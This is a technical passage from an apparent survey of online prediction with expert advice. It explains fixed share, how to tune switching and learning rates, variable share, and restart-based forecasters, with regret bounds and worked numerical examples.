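The derivation fails if either of the first two facts is false. If the chance of switching depended on the time since the last switch, sequences in the same group would have different chances of switching next, and one total per expert would no longer be enough. One total is also not enough if an expert is a base forecaster that starts learning afresh at each switch, because its prediction then depends on when the sequence switched to it.

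### The regret bound

Since fixed share is exponential weights over sequences, the earlier bound for unequal starting weights applies to it. Under logarithmic loss, its regret against a sequence with starting weight P is at most ln(1/P). For a sequence with k switches, P is the product of staying and switching probabilities given above. Replacing the probability of staying, 1 − α + α/N, by the slightly smaller 1 − α gives a simpler lower bound on P, and therefore

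regret ≤ ln N + k ln(N/α) + (n − 1 − k) ln(1/(1 − α))

Now write α* = k/(n − 1) for the fraction of rounds in which the best sequence actually switches, and

H(α*, α) = −α* ln α − (1 − α*) ln(1 − α)

for the cross-entropy of the two rates. This is the average number of nats per round needed to record whether a switch takes place, using a code designed for switches at rate α when they really occur at rate α*. The bound becomes

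regret ≤ (k + 1) ln N + (n − 1) · H(α*, α)

The first term accounts for identifying the expert in each segment and the second for identifying the switch times. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* uses this separation to build other methods. With a different model of the switch times, the first term stays the same and the second becomes minus the logarithm of the probability that model assigns to the actual pattern of switches.

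With ten experts, 1,000 rounds, five switches and α = α* ≈ 0.005, the first term is 13.8 and the second 31.5, so the bound is 45.3 nats. The exhaustive method's bound, the logarithm of the number of sequences, is 43.0. About 0.5 nats of the difference come from the simplification in the proof, which ignores redraws that land on the same expert. The other 1.7 arise because the random procedure doesn't fix the number of switches. At this rate it produces exactly five redraws with probability 0.176, and −ln 0.176 ≈ 1.7.

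The gap stays small for other numbers of switches, as long as α matches the actual rate:

| Switches k | ln M, exhaustive method (nats) | Fixed share with α = k/(n − 1) (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 11.4 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| 20 | 141.9 | 146.4 |
| 100 | 543.8 | 557.5 |

The exhaustive method needs 4.8 × 10¹⁸ weights in the third row, and fixed share needs ten in every row. Both columns are for a forecaster who knows k and n in advance. Choosing α without that knowledge is a separate problem, and a poor choice makes the second term of the bound grow in proportion to n.

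The 45.3-nat bound is nearly tight. In the earlier case with ten possible outcomes, where expert i always gives outcome i probability 1, the loss step puts all the weight on the expert that was right. Fixed share then gives probability 1 − α + α/N to a repeat of the last outcome and α/N to each other outcome. Its total loss is therefore exactly ln(1/P), which is 44.8 nats for a series with five changes, while the best sequence of experts loses nothing. No forecaster can guarantee less than 43.0 nats in this game, so fixed share with the right rate is within 1.8 nats of the best possible guarantee.

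For other exp-concave losses, the bound is the same number divided by η. In the example, this gives 90.6 for square loss with predictions and outcomes between 0 and 1. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* points out that the bound also applies to Vovk's more refined prediction, which replaces the weighted average and reduces the figure to 22.6. For losses that are only convex and lie between 0 and 1, the bound again has the extra term nη/8. With the best η, it is √(1,000 × 45.3/2) ≈ 150, compared with 147 for the exhaustive method.

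All of these bounds increase with the number of rounds even when k stays the same. Herbster and Warmuth's paper also gives an algorithm called variable share, for losses between 0 and 1, in which an expert gives away more of its weight when its latest loss is larger. Its regret is of order k ln N + k ln(L/k), where L is the total loss of the best sequence with k switches, so the bound does not include the number of rounds. If the best sequence predicts almost perfectly, L stays small and so does the regret. Variable share is no use under logarithmic loss because its worst-case regret is infinite, as *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* notes. An expert that has just predicted perfectly gives away no weight, so it can't restore another expert whose weight has fallen to zero.

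### What the prior means

In *Derandomizing Stochastic Prediction Strategies*, Vovk (1999) was the first to interpret fixed share as exponential weights under a prior over sequences. He treats the pool of sequences as a single random predictor that draws one sequence from the prior and copies its predictions. If this random predictor has a total loss of at most L with probability at least p, then under logarithmic loss the forecaster's total loss is at most L + ln(1/p).

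Vovk's version is stronger than the bound above because it can count many sequences together. Suppose that after a switch the new expert is only 0.1 nats per round better than the old one. Ten sequences with equal prior probability make the switch at the right moment or up to nine rounds late. Each loses at most 0.9 nats more than the best of them, but together they have ten times its prior probability, which takes ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats off the bound, so the forecaster's guarantee improves by 1.4 nats. Learning the exact switch time adds much to the bound only when the experts differ so sharply that switching one round late adds a large loss.

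The bound holds for every series of outcomes, so the best expert need not change at random. The prior is a way of distributing weight. Koolen and de Rooij (2008), in *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently*, call it tenuous to read such a prior as a belief about the true sequence of experts, since the experts usually predict the data rather than generate them. They add that a mixture of sequences often predicts much better than any single sequence. For example, two experts who err in opposite directions may both do worse than their average.

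### Adaptive regret and restarts

Adamskiy and colleagues derive the switching bound by another route, through adaptive regret. They compute exactly how much fixed share can lose to the best single expert over any stretch of rounds. In the notation used here, for a stretch of m rounds that starts after round 1 the worst case under logarithmic loss is

ln(N/α) + (m − 1) · ln(1/(1 − α + α/N))

This happens when the expert who is about to be best suffers an infinite loss just before the stretch, which leaves it with the minimum weight α/N. During the stretch, that expert is always right and all the others suffer infinite losses. Fixed share then loses ln(N/α) in the first round, and in each later round it loses about the small amount of weight it has moved to the other experts. With ten experts and α = 0.005, its loss over a stretch of 200 rounds is at most 8.5 nats, of which 7.6 come from the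 first round.

For a stretch that starts in round 1, the bound has ln N in place of ln(N/α). The worst cases for the k + 1 segments of a switching sequence add up to ln(1/P) again, so fixed share's guarantee against sequences follows from its guarantee against every expert on every stretch. In the example with A and B, fixed share has a regret of 3.7 nats over rounds 11 to 20, below the bound of 3.9, while ordinary exponential weights has a regret of 21.3. Adamskiy and colleagues also prove that fixed share is optimal, in the sense that for any other algorithm, some version of fixed share, possibly with a rate that varies over time, has a worst-case adaptive regret that is no larger on any stretch.

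Fixed share can be built from restarts. A new copy of exponential weights starts in every round with equal weights on the N experts, and a second layer of exponential weights combines the copies, giving each new one a fraction α of the total weight. After n rounds there are n copies with N weights each, but under logarithmic loss their combined prediction is identical to that of fixed share, which stores only N weights. The copies can be merged because a restart resets only the weights and leaves the experts' predictions unchanged.

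### The hidden-Markov form and the cost

Koolen and de Rooij describe fixed share as a hidden Markov model, in which a system moves at random between unobserved states and each state produces observations with its own probabilities. Here the hidden state is the current expert in the sequence, and the observation is the outcome, with the probability that this expert assigned to it.

The forward algorithm is the standard way to compute how probable each hidden state is after each observation. It keeps a weight for each state, multiplies it by the probability that the state gave to the new observation, and then distributes it among the next round's states according to the transition probabilities. For fixed share, the multiplication is the loss step and the redistribution is the share step. Koolen and de Rooij prove by induction that the weight in each state equals the joint probability of that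 state and all the outcomes so far.

The advantage of drawing the model is that the running time is proportional to the number of arrows. If every expert had an arrow to every expert in the next round, there would be N² arrows per round. Koolen and de Rooij avoid this with a silent state, which produces no observation and only collects and redistributes weight:

| Arrow | Probability | Number per round |
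|---|---|---|
| From an expert to the same expert in the next round | 1 − α | N |
| From an expert to the silent state | α | N |
| From the silent state to an expert in the next round | 1/N | N |

With a thousand experts, the silent state reduces the number of arrows per round from a million to 3,000. The silent state keeps no record of where its weight came from, so a redraw must be able to return to the same expert. The original version excludes such redraws but is just as fast, because the experts other than i have a total share of 1 − uᵢ. Herbster and Warmuth report constant work per weight in each round.

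Fixed share produces predictions but does not identify the best sequence of experts or when it switched. Its hidden-Markov form allows standard algorithms to recover both after the game. The Viterbi algorithm finds the single most probable sequence of states, and a second, backward pass through the data gives the probability that each expert was the best in each round, given the outcomes of all rounds. The silent state complicates the search for the best sequence, because the model can keep the same expert either by staying or by redrawing it. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* reports that the best sequence can still be found efficiently for fixed share.

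### Sharing that depends on the pair of experts

Equal sharing ignores any knowledge of which switches are likely. The derivation also works if every pair of experts has its own switching probability. *Adaptive time series forecasting with markovian variance switching* (2024) presents fixed share as a special case of this general method, which Mourtada and Maillard call MarkovHedge. After the loss step, the new share of expert i is the sum over all j of uⱼ times the probability of moving from j to i. By the same proof, the regret against a sequence of experts is at most 1/η times the sum of ln(1/probability) over the first expert and each later stay or switch.

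Computing N sums of N terms each takes N² multiplications per round. With ten experts, that is 100 multiplications, too few to matter in practice. With 10,000 experts it is 100 million, compared with about 30,000 for the three sets of arrows in fixed share. The current shares still take up N numbers in memory, but the table of probabilities has N² entries.

The update takes little computation if most of the transition probabilities are zero. Suppose that 100 experts each add a different fixed correction to a temperature forecast and that the best correction drifts slowly. A forecaster can then let weight move only to the two neighbouring corrections. Each expert has at most three transitions, and identifying the new expert at a switch adds ln 2 ≈ 0.7 nats to the bound instead of ln 100 ≈ 4.6. However, a sequence that jumps directly between distant corrections has a starting weight of zero,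 so the bound gives no guarantee for it. Adding a small amount of equal sharing makes the bound finite again and requires one silent state.

The probabilities can also change during the game, because the update uses each round's probabilities only when that round arrives. This lets Mourtada and Maillard admit new experts partway through, such as a weather model that did not exist at the start. Sequences that name an expert before its arrival get a starting weight of zero, so its missing predictions never enter the average. When an eleventh expert joins ten others, it starts with a share of 1/11, and the other ten divide the remaining 10/11. A sequence that switches to the newcomer as it arrives incurs a penalty of ln 11 ≈ 2.4 nats at that step, with no extra penalty for the timing of the switch. A sequence that stays with one of the old experts incurs about 0.1 nats. The work per round remains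 proportional to the number of experts present.

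## Setting the switching rate and the learning rate

In the running example of ten experts, 1,000 rounds and five switches, fixed share has a regret of at most 45.3 nats if α = k/(n − 1). To use that rate, the forecaster has to know in advance how often the best sequence will switch, which is rarely possible. The regret from a bad guess has a simple formula, and several methods avoid guessing but have somewhat larger regret, need more computation, or both.

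### The penalty for a wrong rate

In the fixed-share bound, (k + 1) ln N + (n − 1) · H(α*, α), the cross-entropy H is smallest when α equals the actual switching frequency α*. For any other rate, the excess over this minimum is the relative entropy

D(α*, α) = α* ln(α*/α) + (1 − α*) ln((1 − α*)/(1 − α))

so a wrong rate adds (n − 1) · D(α*, α) to the bound. In the running example, α* is about 0.005.

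| Rate α | Added by the wrong rate (nats) | Regret bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 7.0 | 52.3 |
| 0.0025 | 1.0 | 46.3 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 45.3 |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 46.8 |
| 0.05 | 34.5 | 79.8 |
| 0.2 | 198.4 | 243.7 |

An error by a factor of two hardly matters, but a rate ten times too high adds about five times as much to the bound as a rate ten times too low. With α = 0.05, the forecaster moves too much weight to bad experts in each of the 994 rounds without a switch. This adds 46 nats, while the smaller penalty for the five switches subtracts only 11.5. With α = 0.0005, each of the five switches adds ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, and the rounds without a switch subtract 4.5 nats in total. At α = 0 the bound is infinite if there is any switch.

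The penalty for a wrong switching rate occurs in actual play, not only in the proof's bound. In the earlier game with ten outcomes, where expert i always gives outcome i probability 1, fixed share loses 44.8 nats at the right rate and 74.6 at α = 0.05. The penalty grows in proportion to n. If the best sequence switches about once in 200 rounds, a forecaster with α = 0.05 can lose an extra 34,500 nats over a million rounds.

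The rate α* comes from one particular sequence of experts. On a given set of data, some other rate α̂ may give fixed share its smallest loss, because many sequences contribute to the forecast. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* includes a result by Monteleoni and Jaakkola for this case: under logarithmic loss, fixed share with rate α loses at most (n − 1) · D(α̂, α) more than fixed share with rate α̂. The proof compares the two priors:

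1. A sequence with s redraws has a different starting weight under each rate. The ratio of the two weights is (α/α̂)ˢ · ((1 − α)/(1 − α̂))^(n − 1 − s).
2. The difference in loss is minus the logarithm of the average of this ratio. The average runs over all sequences, weighted by their probability under rate α̂ given all the outcomes.
3. Minus the logarithm is convex, so the difference is at most the average of s ln(α̂/α) + (n − 1 − s) ln((1 − α̂)/(1 − α)).
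4. The loss is at its minimum at α̂, so its derivative there is zero. This forces the average of s to be exactly (n − 1)α̂, which turns the expression into (n − 1) · D(α̂, α).

### A rate that falls over time

The remedy that takes the least computation is to lower the switching rate over time. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* sets the probability of a redraw after round t to 1 − e^(−c/t), which is close to c/t when t is large. With c = 1, the probability is about 0.095 after round 10 and 0.001 after round 1,000. The method still needs only one weight per expert, so N experts require N updates per round.

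The bound has three parts. Never redrawing has probability e^(−c(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))), and the sum in the exponent is at most 1 + ln(n − 1). A switch after round t then adds at most ln(t/c), which is at most ln((n − 1)/c). Naming the k + 1 experts adds the usual (k + 1) ln N. Together,

regret ≤ (k + 1) ln N + c(1 + ln(n − 1)) + k ln((n − 1)/c)

With c = 1, the running example gives 13.8 + 7.9 + 34.5, or about 56.3 nats, 11 more than tuned fixed share. Early switches add less than this worst case assumes. If the five switches divide the game evenly, the same argument gives about 51.7 nats.

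The constant c must also be chosen, but a poor choice adds only an amount of order ln n for a fixed number of switches. In the example, the best value is about 0.63, which lowers the bound only from 56.3 to 55.6.

The method does worse when switches are frequent. With k switches, its bound exceeds that of tuned fixed share by roughly k ln k, so with 100 switches it is 931 nats instead of 557.5. The forecaster also adapts more slowly in a long game. After a million rounds, the smallest possible weight is about 10⁻⁷, and an expert at that weight that is 0.1 nats per round better than the others needs about 160 rounds to catch up, compared with 76 at a constant switching rate of 0.005.

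The bound also keeps growing when the switches have stopped. With no switches at all it is ln N + 1 + ln(n − 1), or 10.2 nats after 1,000 rounds, whereas ordinary exponential weights has a bound of 2.3. The cause is that the numbers 1/t add up to infinity, so the prior gives probability zero to the event that no redraw ever happens again. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* therefore gives a second schedule, with redraw probability 1 − e^(−cτ(t)), where the numbers τ(t) add up to 1. One such choice is

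τ(t) = 1/ln(t + e − 1) − 1/ln(t + e)

With the second schedule, the bound depends on the round of the last switch instead of n. For one switch after round 100, the bound is 13.3 nats however long the game lasts, while the first schedule gives 17.1 after 1,000 rounds and 24.0 after a million. For five switches, the last of them near round 1,000, the bound is 68.7 nats, worse than the first schedule's 56.3. The second schedule suits cases like the *Dorian Gray* experiment, where a single switch is enough.

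### Counting past switches

A forecaster can instead learn the switching rate from the data. If the best expert has changed 20 times in the first 1,000 rounds, a rate near 0.02 is a sensible guess for the next round. Volf and Willems used this idea in the switching method, an algorithm they designed to combine two data compressors.

The prior over switching sequences now has two stages. A random draw first fixes α, with density 1/(π√(α(1 − α))) between 0 and 1, and the sequence then redraws its expert with probability α after each round, as in fixed share. This density, known as the Jeffreys prior, favours rates close to 0 or 1. The forecaster never sees α, but the average over the possible rates has a simple form. If a sequence has redrawn s times by round t, the probability that it redraws after round t is

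(s + ½)/t

After 1,000 rounds with 20 redraws this is 0.0205.

Because of the count s, one weight per expert is no longer enough:

1. Fixed share merges all sequences that name the same expert in round t. Now two such sequences can have different counts and so different chances of switching next.
2. Sequences that agree on both the expert and the count still have the same chances. The forecaster can merge those, and needs one weight for each pair of expert and count.
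3. Before round t, the count can be anything from 0 to t − 1, so there are N · t weights.
4. Over n rounds this adds up to N · n(n + 1)/2 updates, which is proportional to Nn².

The loss step multiplies every weight by e^(−η·loss) of its expert and divides by the total, giving u(i, s). The share step after round t is then

new v(i, s) = ((t − s − ½)/t) · u(i, s) + ((s − ½)/t) · (1/N) Σⱼ u(j, s − 1)

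The first term is the weight of sequences that stay with expert i and whose count stays the same. The second term, which appears only when s is at least 1, is the weight of sequences that redraw, which raises their count by one.

In the earlier example, expert A gives probability 0.9 to what happens and expert B gives 0.1. After two rounds there are six weights.

| Redraws so far | Weight on A | Weight on B |
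|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.460 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.163 | 0.087 |
| 2 | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Total | 0.765 | 0.235 |

The forecaster predicts using only the totals in the last row, but it needs all six numbers to compute the next ones. Fixed share with α = 0.05 would have 0.96 of its weight on A by now. The switching method has less weight on A because it does not assume a particular switching rate at the start, and it keeps weight on high rates until the counts provide evidence against them.

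The price in regret is small. For any pattern of redraws, the two-stage prior gives a probability at least 1/(2√n) times the probability under the best fixed α. The switching method therefore loses at most

ln 2 + ½ ln n

more than fixed share with the best rate in hindsight. That is 4.1 nats for 1,000 rounds, which raises the bound in the running example from 45.3 to 49.4. The term ½ ln n matches Merhav's lower bound for learning one unknown parameter, and here the parameter is α. The guarantee compares the method with the actual loss of the best fixed share, so when fixed share does much better than its own bound, the switching method does too.

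Bousquet's 2003 note derives the same method from Bayes' rule, starting from unpublished work by Herbster. He notes that the forecaster doesn't need a separate weight vector for each candidate α, but its memory grows linearly with the number of rounds, which can be a problem in practice. Any prior on α works as long as a sequence's starting weight depends only on its length and its number of switches. Bousquet gives updates for the Jeffreys prior and for a uniform prior, and states the same extra loss for both, which can't be right for the uniform prior. His own update gives a sequence with no switches a starting weight of 1/(Nn), so the extra loss there is ln n, or 6.9 nats after 1,000 rounds. The Jeffreys prior avoids this because it puts more weight on rates near zero.

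With ten experts, the switching method makes 5 million weight updates over 1,000 rounds, which is trivial. Over a million rounds it makes 5 × 10¹² updates, which take about 83 minutes at a billion updates per second, while fixed share takes a hundredth of a second. A forecaster who caps the number of switches at K can drop all weights for higher switch counts. This leaves N(K + 1) weights per round for N experts and doesn't change the guarantee against sequences with at most K switches.

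### Running several rates at once

A forecaster can run R copies of fixed share, each with a different switching rate α, and combine them by exponential weights as if they were experts. If the copies start with equal weights, the combination loses at most ln R nats more than the best copy. Regret also comes from the gap between the best rate and the nearest rate among the copies.

How many copies are enough follows from the penalty formula. For rates close to α*, the penalty is about

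(n − 1)(α − α*)² / (2α*(1 − α*))

Keeping this below a constant requires neighbouring rates to be within order √(α*(1 − α*)/n) of each other. The rates are therefore closer together near 0 and 1 than in the middle, and about √n of them cover the range. One such list spaces the rates evenly in the angle θ, where α = sin²θ. With 32 rates and 1,000 rounds, using the nearest rate instead of α* adds at most about 1.2 nats and the ln 32 term adds 3.5, so the bound in the running example is about 50 nats.

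Monteleoni and Jaakkola proposed a grid of this kind, which takes total time of order Nn^1.5. According to *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, it matches the switching method's bound up to a constant, but the forecaster must know n in advance to choose the rates, and the rates come from a numerical optimisation, so there is no closed formula for the constant. A later scheme has explicit rates and an exact bound, and its grid can grow during the game, but its regret is somewhat larger.

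| Method | Must know in advance | Regret bound in the example (nats) | Order of total time | Weight updates in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share, α = k/(n − 1) | k and n | 45.3 | Nn | 10,000 |
| Falling rate, c = 1 | nothing | 56.3 | Nn | 10,000 |
| Switching method | nothing | 49.4 | Nn² | 5,005,000 |
| Grid of 32 rates | n | about 50 | Nn^1.5 | 320,000 |

With five switches in 1,000 rounds, the method that needs the most computation improves on the one that needs no extra computation by only 7 nats. The gap matters when switches are common. With 100 switches, the bound is 931 nats for the falling rate and 562 nats for the switching method.

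Running only eleven copies, with rates of 0, 1/999, 2/999, 4/999 and so on up to 512/999, does nearly as well. Some rate on this list is always within a factor of about 1.4 of the right one, and when switches are rare the mismatch adds at most about 0.06 nats per switch. In the running example the bound is 47.8 nats, below the switching method's, because ln 11 is only 2.4. With 100 switches it is 564 nats, about 2 above the switching method's. The longer grid is better only when there are many switches and a few dozen nats matter.

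All these methods are designed to find one good rate for the whole game. If the frequency of switching changes, the forecaster can use a tracking method in the top layer too, so that its weight moves between the copies. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* suggests letting weight drift between neighbouring rates, and proves that the added regret is at most (d + 2) ln(n + 1), where d is the total number of steps that the best rate moves along the list. Four steps in 1,000 rounds would add up to about 41 nats, so this is worthwhile only in long games, where a constant rate that is wrong much of the time would lose far more.

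*Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (Hu, 2026) keeps the form of the share update but uses a trained Transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to set the update's parameters after each round's losses. For fixed share with any such controller, the total-weight argument still bounds the regret under logarithmic loss by ln N, plus ln(N/α) for each switch and ln(1/(1 − α)) for each other round, where α is the rate the controller chose for that point. A controller can therefore beat a constant rate by raising α just before switches, but the bound can be arbitrarily large if the controller chooses badly.

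### Tuning for losses that are only convex

For an exp-concave loss, the loss formula fixes the learning rate η, and only α depends on the number of switches. For losses that are merely convex and lie between 0 and 1, η depends on it as well. Write C for the fixed-share bound in nats, 45.3 in the running example. The regret is then at most

C/η + nη/8

and the best learning rate is η = √(8C/n). With five switches this is 0.60 and the regret is at most 150. With no switches, C is only 2.3 and the best η is 0.14. A forecaster who tunes η for a single best expert and then meets five switches has a bound of 351, even with the right α.

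The learning rate has to suit the length of the segments. In a segment of 167 rounds, the forecaster has little time to find the best expert, so it has to react strongly to each loss and accept more noise. The best η for segments of this length is about 0.6, whether the game has 1,000 rounds or a million.

György and colleagues give general regret rates of order √((k + 1) n ln n) if the forecaster knows the number of switches, k, and (k + 1)√(n ln n) if it doesn't. The second rate is larger by a factor of √(k + 1), which is 10 for 99 switches. It comes from using an η of order √((ln n)/n), which doesn't depend on k. Since C is of order (k + 1) ln n, C/η is of order (k + 1)√(n ln n).

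When n is also unknown, both rates have to change during the game. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, do this by raising each weight to the power ηₜ/ηₜ₋₁ before the loss step of round t. A weight is roughly e^(−η · past loss), so this converts the old weights to the new learning rate. When η falls, the exponent is below 1 and the weights move closer together. Their bound holds for any sequences ηₜ and αₜ that never increase. With αₜ = 1/t and ηₜ = √(ln(Nt)/t), it is of order (k + 1)√(n ln(Nn)), which matches the rate above for unknown k.

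Running several copies of fixed share also avoids the factor √(k + 1). Eleven copies assume 0, 1, 2, 4, … , 512 switches, each with the α and η that suit its assumption. Combining them by exponential weights adds at most √((n/2) ln 11) ≈ 35 to the regret over 1,000 rounds. In the running example, the copy that assumes four switches has a regret bound of 151, so the total is at most 186, compared with 150 for a forecaster who knows k and 351 for one who tunes for no switches. The added term doesn't grow with k, so the regret is again of order √((k + 1) n ln n). This takes 110 weights instead of ten and requires knowing n.

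### Variable share and small losses

Fixed share moves weight away from the best expert even in rounds when that expert predicts perfectly. In Herbster and Warmuth's variable share, an expert with loss ℓ, between 0 and 1, keeps the fraction (1 − α)^ℓ of its weight and gives the rest away. In the notation used here,

new vᵢ = (1 − α)^(ℓᵢ) uᵢ + (1/N) Σⱼ (1 − (1 − α)^(ℓⱼ)) uⱼ

An expert with loss 1 gives away a fraction α of its weight, as in fixed share, and one with loss 0 gives away none. At α = 0.05, an expert with loss 0.01 gives away about 0.05% of its weight.

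Suppose there are two experts, and A predicts perfectly for 1,000 rounds while B keeps incurring losses. A shares none of its weight, so B's weight shrinks to almost nothing. If A then has a loss of 1 in one round, it shares 5% of its weight, half of which goes to B. That brings B's weight back to about 2.5%, and B recovers from there as it would under fixed share.

In the fixed-share bound, staying with an expert adds ln(1/(1 − α)) per round, or (n − 1 − k) ln(1/(1 − α)) over the game. Variable share multiplies the per-round term by the expert's loss ℓ in that round, so the total is L ln(1/(1 − α)), where L is the total loss of the best switching sequence. The best α is therefore near k/L instead of k/n, and each switch adds about ln(NL/k). A new expert gets no weight until the old one has incurred some loss, but this adds only a constant per switch. If the old expert loses less than 1 in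 the whole next segment, the benchmark could have kept it with little extra loss. If it loses more, it has shared enough weight by the time its loss reaches 1.

If the best sequence has a total loss of L = 10 and makes k = 5 switches in 1,000 rounds, the part of the bound due to the switch times falls from about 5 ln 200 = 26.5 to about 5 ln 2 = 3.5, up to constants. Over a million rounds, with the same L and k, it would fall from 61 to 3.5. If the best sequence loses a fixed amount in every round, L grows with n and most of the advantage disappears. The rate α still needs tuning, now to k/L, and L is no easier to guess than n.

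Plain fixed share also has a smaller regret bound when losses are small, even if the loss function is only convex. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues replace one inequality in the proof so that the noise term in each round is proportional to the forecaster's loss instead of being a constant η/8. With the right η, the regret is then at most √(2LC) + C. In the running example with L = 20, this bound is 88, compared with 150 from the ordinary bound. Unlike in variable share, C still contains a logarithm of n.

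### Sharing as a floor under the weights

Exponential weights is also the solution of an optimisation problem. After each round, the new weights v are those that minimise

η · (average loss of the experts under v) + Σᵢ vᵢ ln(vᵢ/old vᵢ)

The first term shifts weight towards experts that just did well. The second, the relative entropy between the new and old weights, keeps the change small. Methods that balance a loss against a measure of distance in this way are called mirror descent.

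Switching is difficult because some weights fall to nearly zero. The relative entropy from "all weight on expert i" to the current weights is ln(1/vᵢ), so the distance to a new best expert can be very large. The direct fix is to keep the weights inside a region where each is at least α/N. Herbster and Warmuth (2001), in *Tracking the Best Linear Predictor*, used this kind of step for linear combinations of experts. After each round they project the weights, moving them to the nearest point in a suitable region.

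Projection and sharing both keep every weight at or above α/N, so the distance to any new expert is at most ln(N/α), the amount each switch adds to the fixed-share bound. But they adjust the weights differently. Suppose there are ten experts and α = 0.05, so the floor is 0.005. If the leader has 0.82 of the weight and the others have 0.02 each, projection changes nothing, while fixed share lowers the leader to 0.784 and raises the others to 0.024. If the others have only 0.001 each, projection raises them to 0.005 and takes the difference from the leader.

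Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove almost the same guarantee for both. For a single-expert benchmark with k switches and losses between 0 and 1, the projected method has a regret of at most

(ln N)/η + (k/η) ln(N/α) + (η/8 + α)n

The bound for fixed share has the term (n − 1 − k)/η · ln(1/(1 − α)) where the bound for projection has αn. In the running example, with the same α and η, the bounds are 147 for projection and 150 for fixed share.

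Their analysis also covers benchmarks that mix experts. Such a benchmark is a set of weights on the experts in each round, and its movement is the total weight that moves between experts over all rounds. Moving a tenth of the weight from A to B counts as a tenth of a switch. The bound is then the same, with the total movement in place of k. A benchmark that goes from A to B in a hundred equal steps has a total movement of 1, so the bound is no larger than for one sudden switch.

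## Remembering when the last switch happened

The switching method needs computation of order Nn² because it keeps a weight for every possible number of past switches. Some forecasters instead have to track the round s in which the current segment began. In round t there are t candidates for s, so the number of weights again grows in every round.

### A weight for every possible start

Suppose the chance of rain stays steady for long periods and occasionally jumps. Laplace's rule suits a steady period. After d days, r of them rainy, it predicts rain with probability (r + 1)/(d + 2). Over m days, its regret against the best constant probability is at most ln(m + 1). After a jump the old counts are misleading, so the rule does better if it restarts from zero. The forecaster doesn't know when to restart, so it starts a new copy of the rule every day and weights the copies by how well each has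 predicted.

György and colleagues set out this method for any base forecaster. Write vₜ(s) for the weight, before round t, of the copy that started in round s, and ℓₜ(s) for that copy's loss in round t. Let p(t|s) be the prior probability that a new segment starts in round t if the current one started in round s. The weights start with v₁(1) = 1 and then follow

vₜ(s) = vₜ₋₁(s) · (1 − p(t|s)) · e^(−ηℓₜ₋₁(s)), for s = 1, …, t − 1

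vₜ(t) = Σₛ vₜ₋₁(s) · p(t|s) · e^(−ηℓₜ₋₁(s)), with the sum over s = 1, …, t − 1

The forecaster first reduces each copy's weight according to its latest loss. It then moves a fraction p(t|s) of what remains to the new copy. The forecast is the average of the copies' predictions, weighted by vₜ(s). One weight per start is enough because all switching patterns with the same last switch use the same copy now and have the same chances of switching next.

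In this example, four days turn out dry, dry, rainy and rainy, the loss is logarithmic, η = 1, and the switch probability is 0.1 in every round.

1. Only copy 1 exists, and it predicts rain with probability 1/2. The day is dry, so its weight falls from 1 to 0.5. Of this, 0.45 stays and 0.05 goes to copy 2.
2. Copy 1 has seen one dry day and predicts 1/3, while copy 2 predicts 1/2. The forecast is (0.45 × 1/3 + 0.05 × 1/2)/0.5 = 0.35. After another dry day the weights are 0.30 and 0.025. Each copy keeps nine tenths, and the other tenth, 0.0325 in total, goes to copy 3.
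3. The three copies predict 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2, and the forecast is 0.28. It rains, which multiplies the weights by exactly these probabilities. The sharing then gives copy 4 a weight of 0.009.
4. The four copies predict 2/5, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2, and the forecast is 0.46. Laplace's rule without restarts would give 0.40.

| Round | Share of copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Forecast of rain | Outcome |
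|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | | | | 0.50 | dry |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | | | 0.35 | dry |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.10 | | 0.28 | rain |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.46 | rain |

Copy 3 started on the first rainy day. If the rain continues, it outweighs copy 1 after five rainy days.

The four rounds take 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 steps of the base forecaster, and n rounds take n(n + 1)/2. For 10,000 rounds that is about 50 million steps, a trivial amount of computation for Laplace's rule. But if the base forecaster is a model that takes a second to update, 10,000 rounds take 19 months with restarts and less than three hours without. The forecaster must also store every copy of the base forecaster.

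György and colleagues show that, for an exp-concave loss, the regret is at most the sum of the base forecaster's regrets over the segments plus (1/η) ln(1/P), where P is the prior probability of the actual switch times. If the base forecaster is exponential weights over N experts, each segment adds (ln N)/η, as in fixed share. In the rain example with 1,000 days, five jumps and a switch probability of 5/999, the switch times add 31.5 nats and Laplace's rule adds about ln 168 ≈ 5.1 nats in each of the six segments, so the bound is 62 nats.

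### When the chance of a switch depends on the segment's length

Under fixed share, a switch is as likely three rounds after the last one as 3,000 rounds after it. Real changes may come in bursts, with long quiet periods between them. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* describes a run-length prior for such data, which draws the length of each segment independently from a distribution τ. The chance of a switch after m rounds of a segment is then τ(m) divided by the probability that the segment lasts at least m rounds.

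One of the priors that György and colleagues list sets the switch probability to ½/(m + 1), where m is the number of rounds since the last switch. The probability is 1/4 after one round and 1/202 after 100 rounds. Suppose the best sequence stays with one expert for 800 rounds and then switches every five rounds until round 1,000, for 40 switches in total. The switch times add 168 nats to the bound of fixed share with the best constant rate, and 136 nats to the bound of this run-length prior. If the 40 switches are evenly spread over the game, they still add 168 nats for fixed share, but about 217 for the run-length prior. The run-length prior does better on bursts because it assigns a high probability to a switch soon after the last one, and for the same reason it does worse when the segments are all of medium length.

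The distribution τ can also give some probability to a segment that never ends. The bound then stops growing after the last switch, as it does for the faster of the two falling rates in the previous section. If half the probability goes to endless segments and the rest is spread over finite lengths by the formula for τ(t) used there, the bound is 61 nats in the running example of ten experts, 1,000 rounds and five switches. It is 68.7 nats for the falling rate and 45.3 for tuned fixed share.

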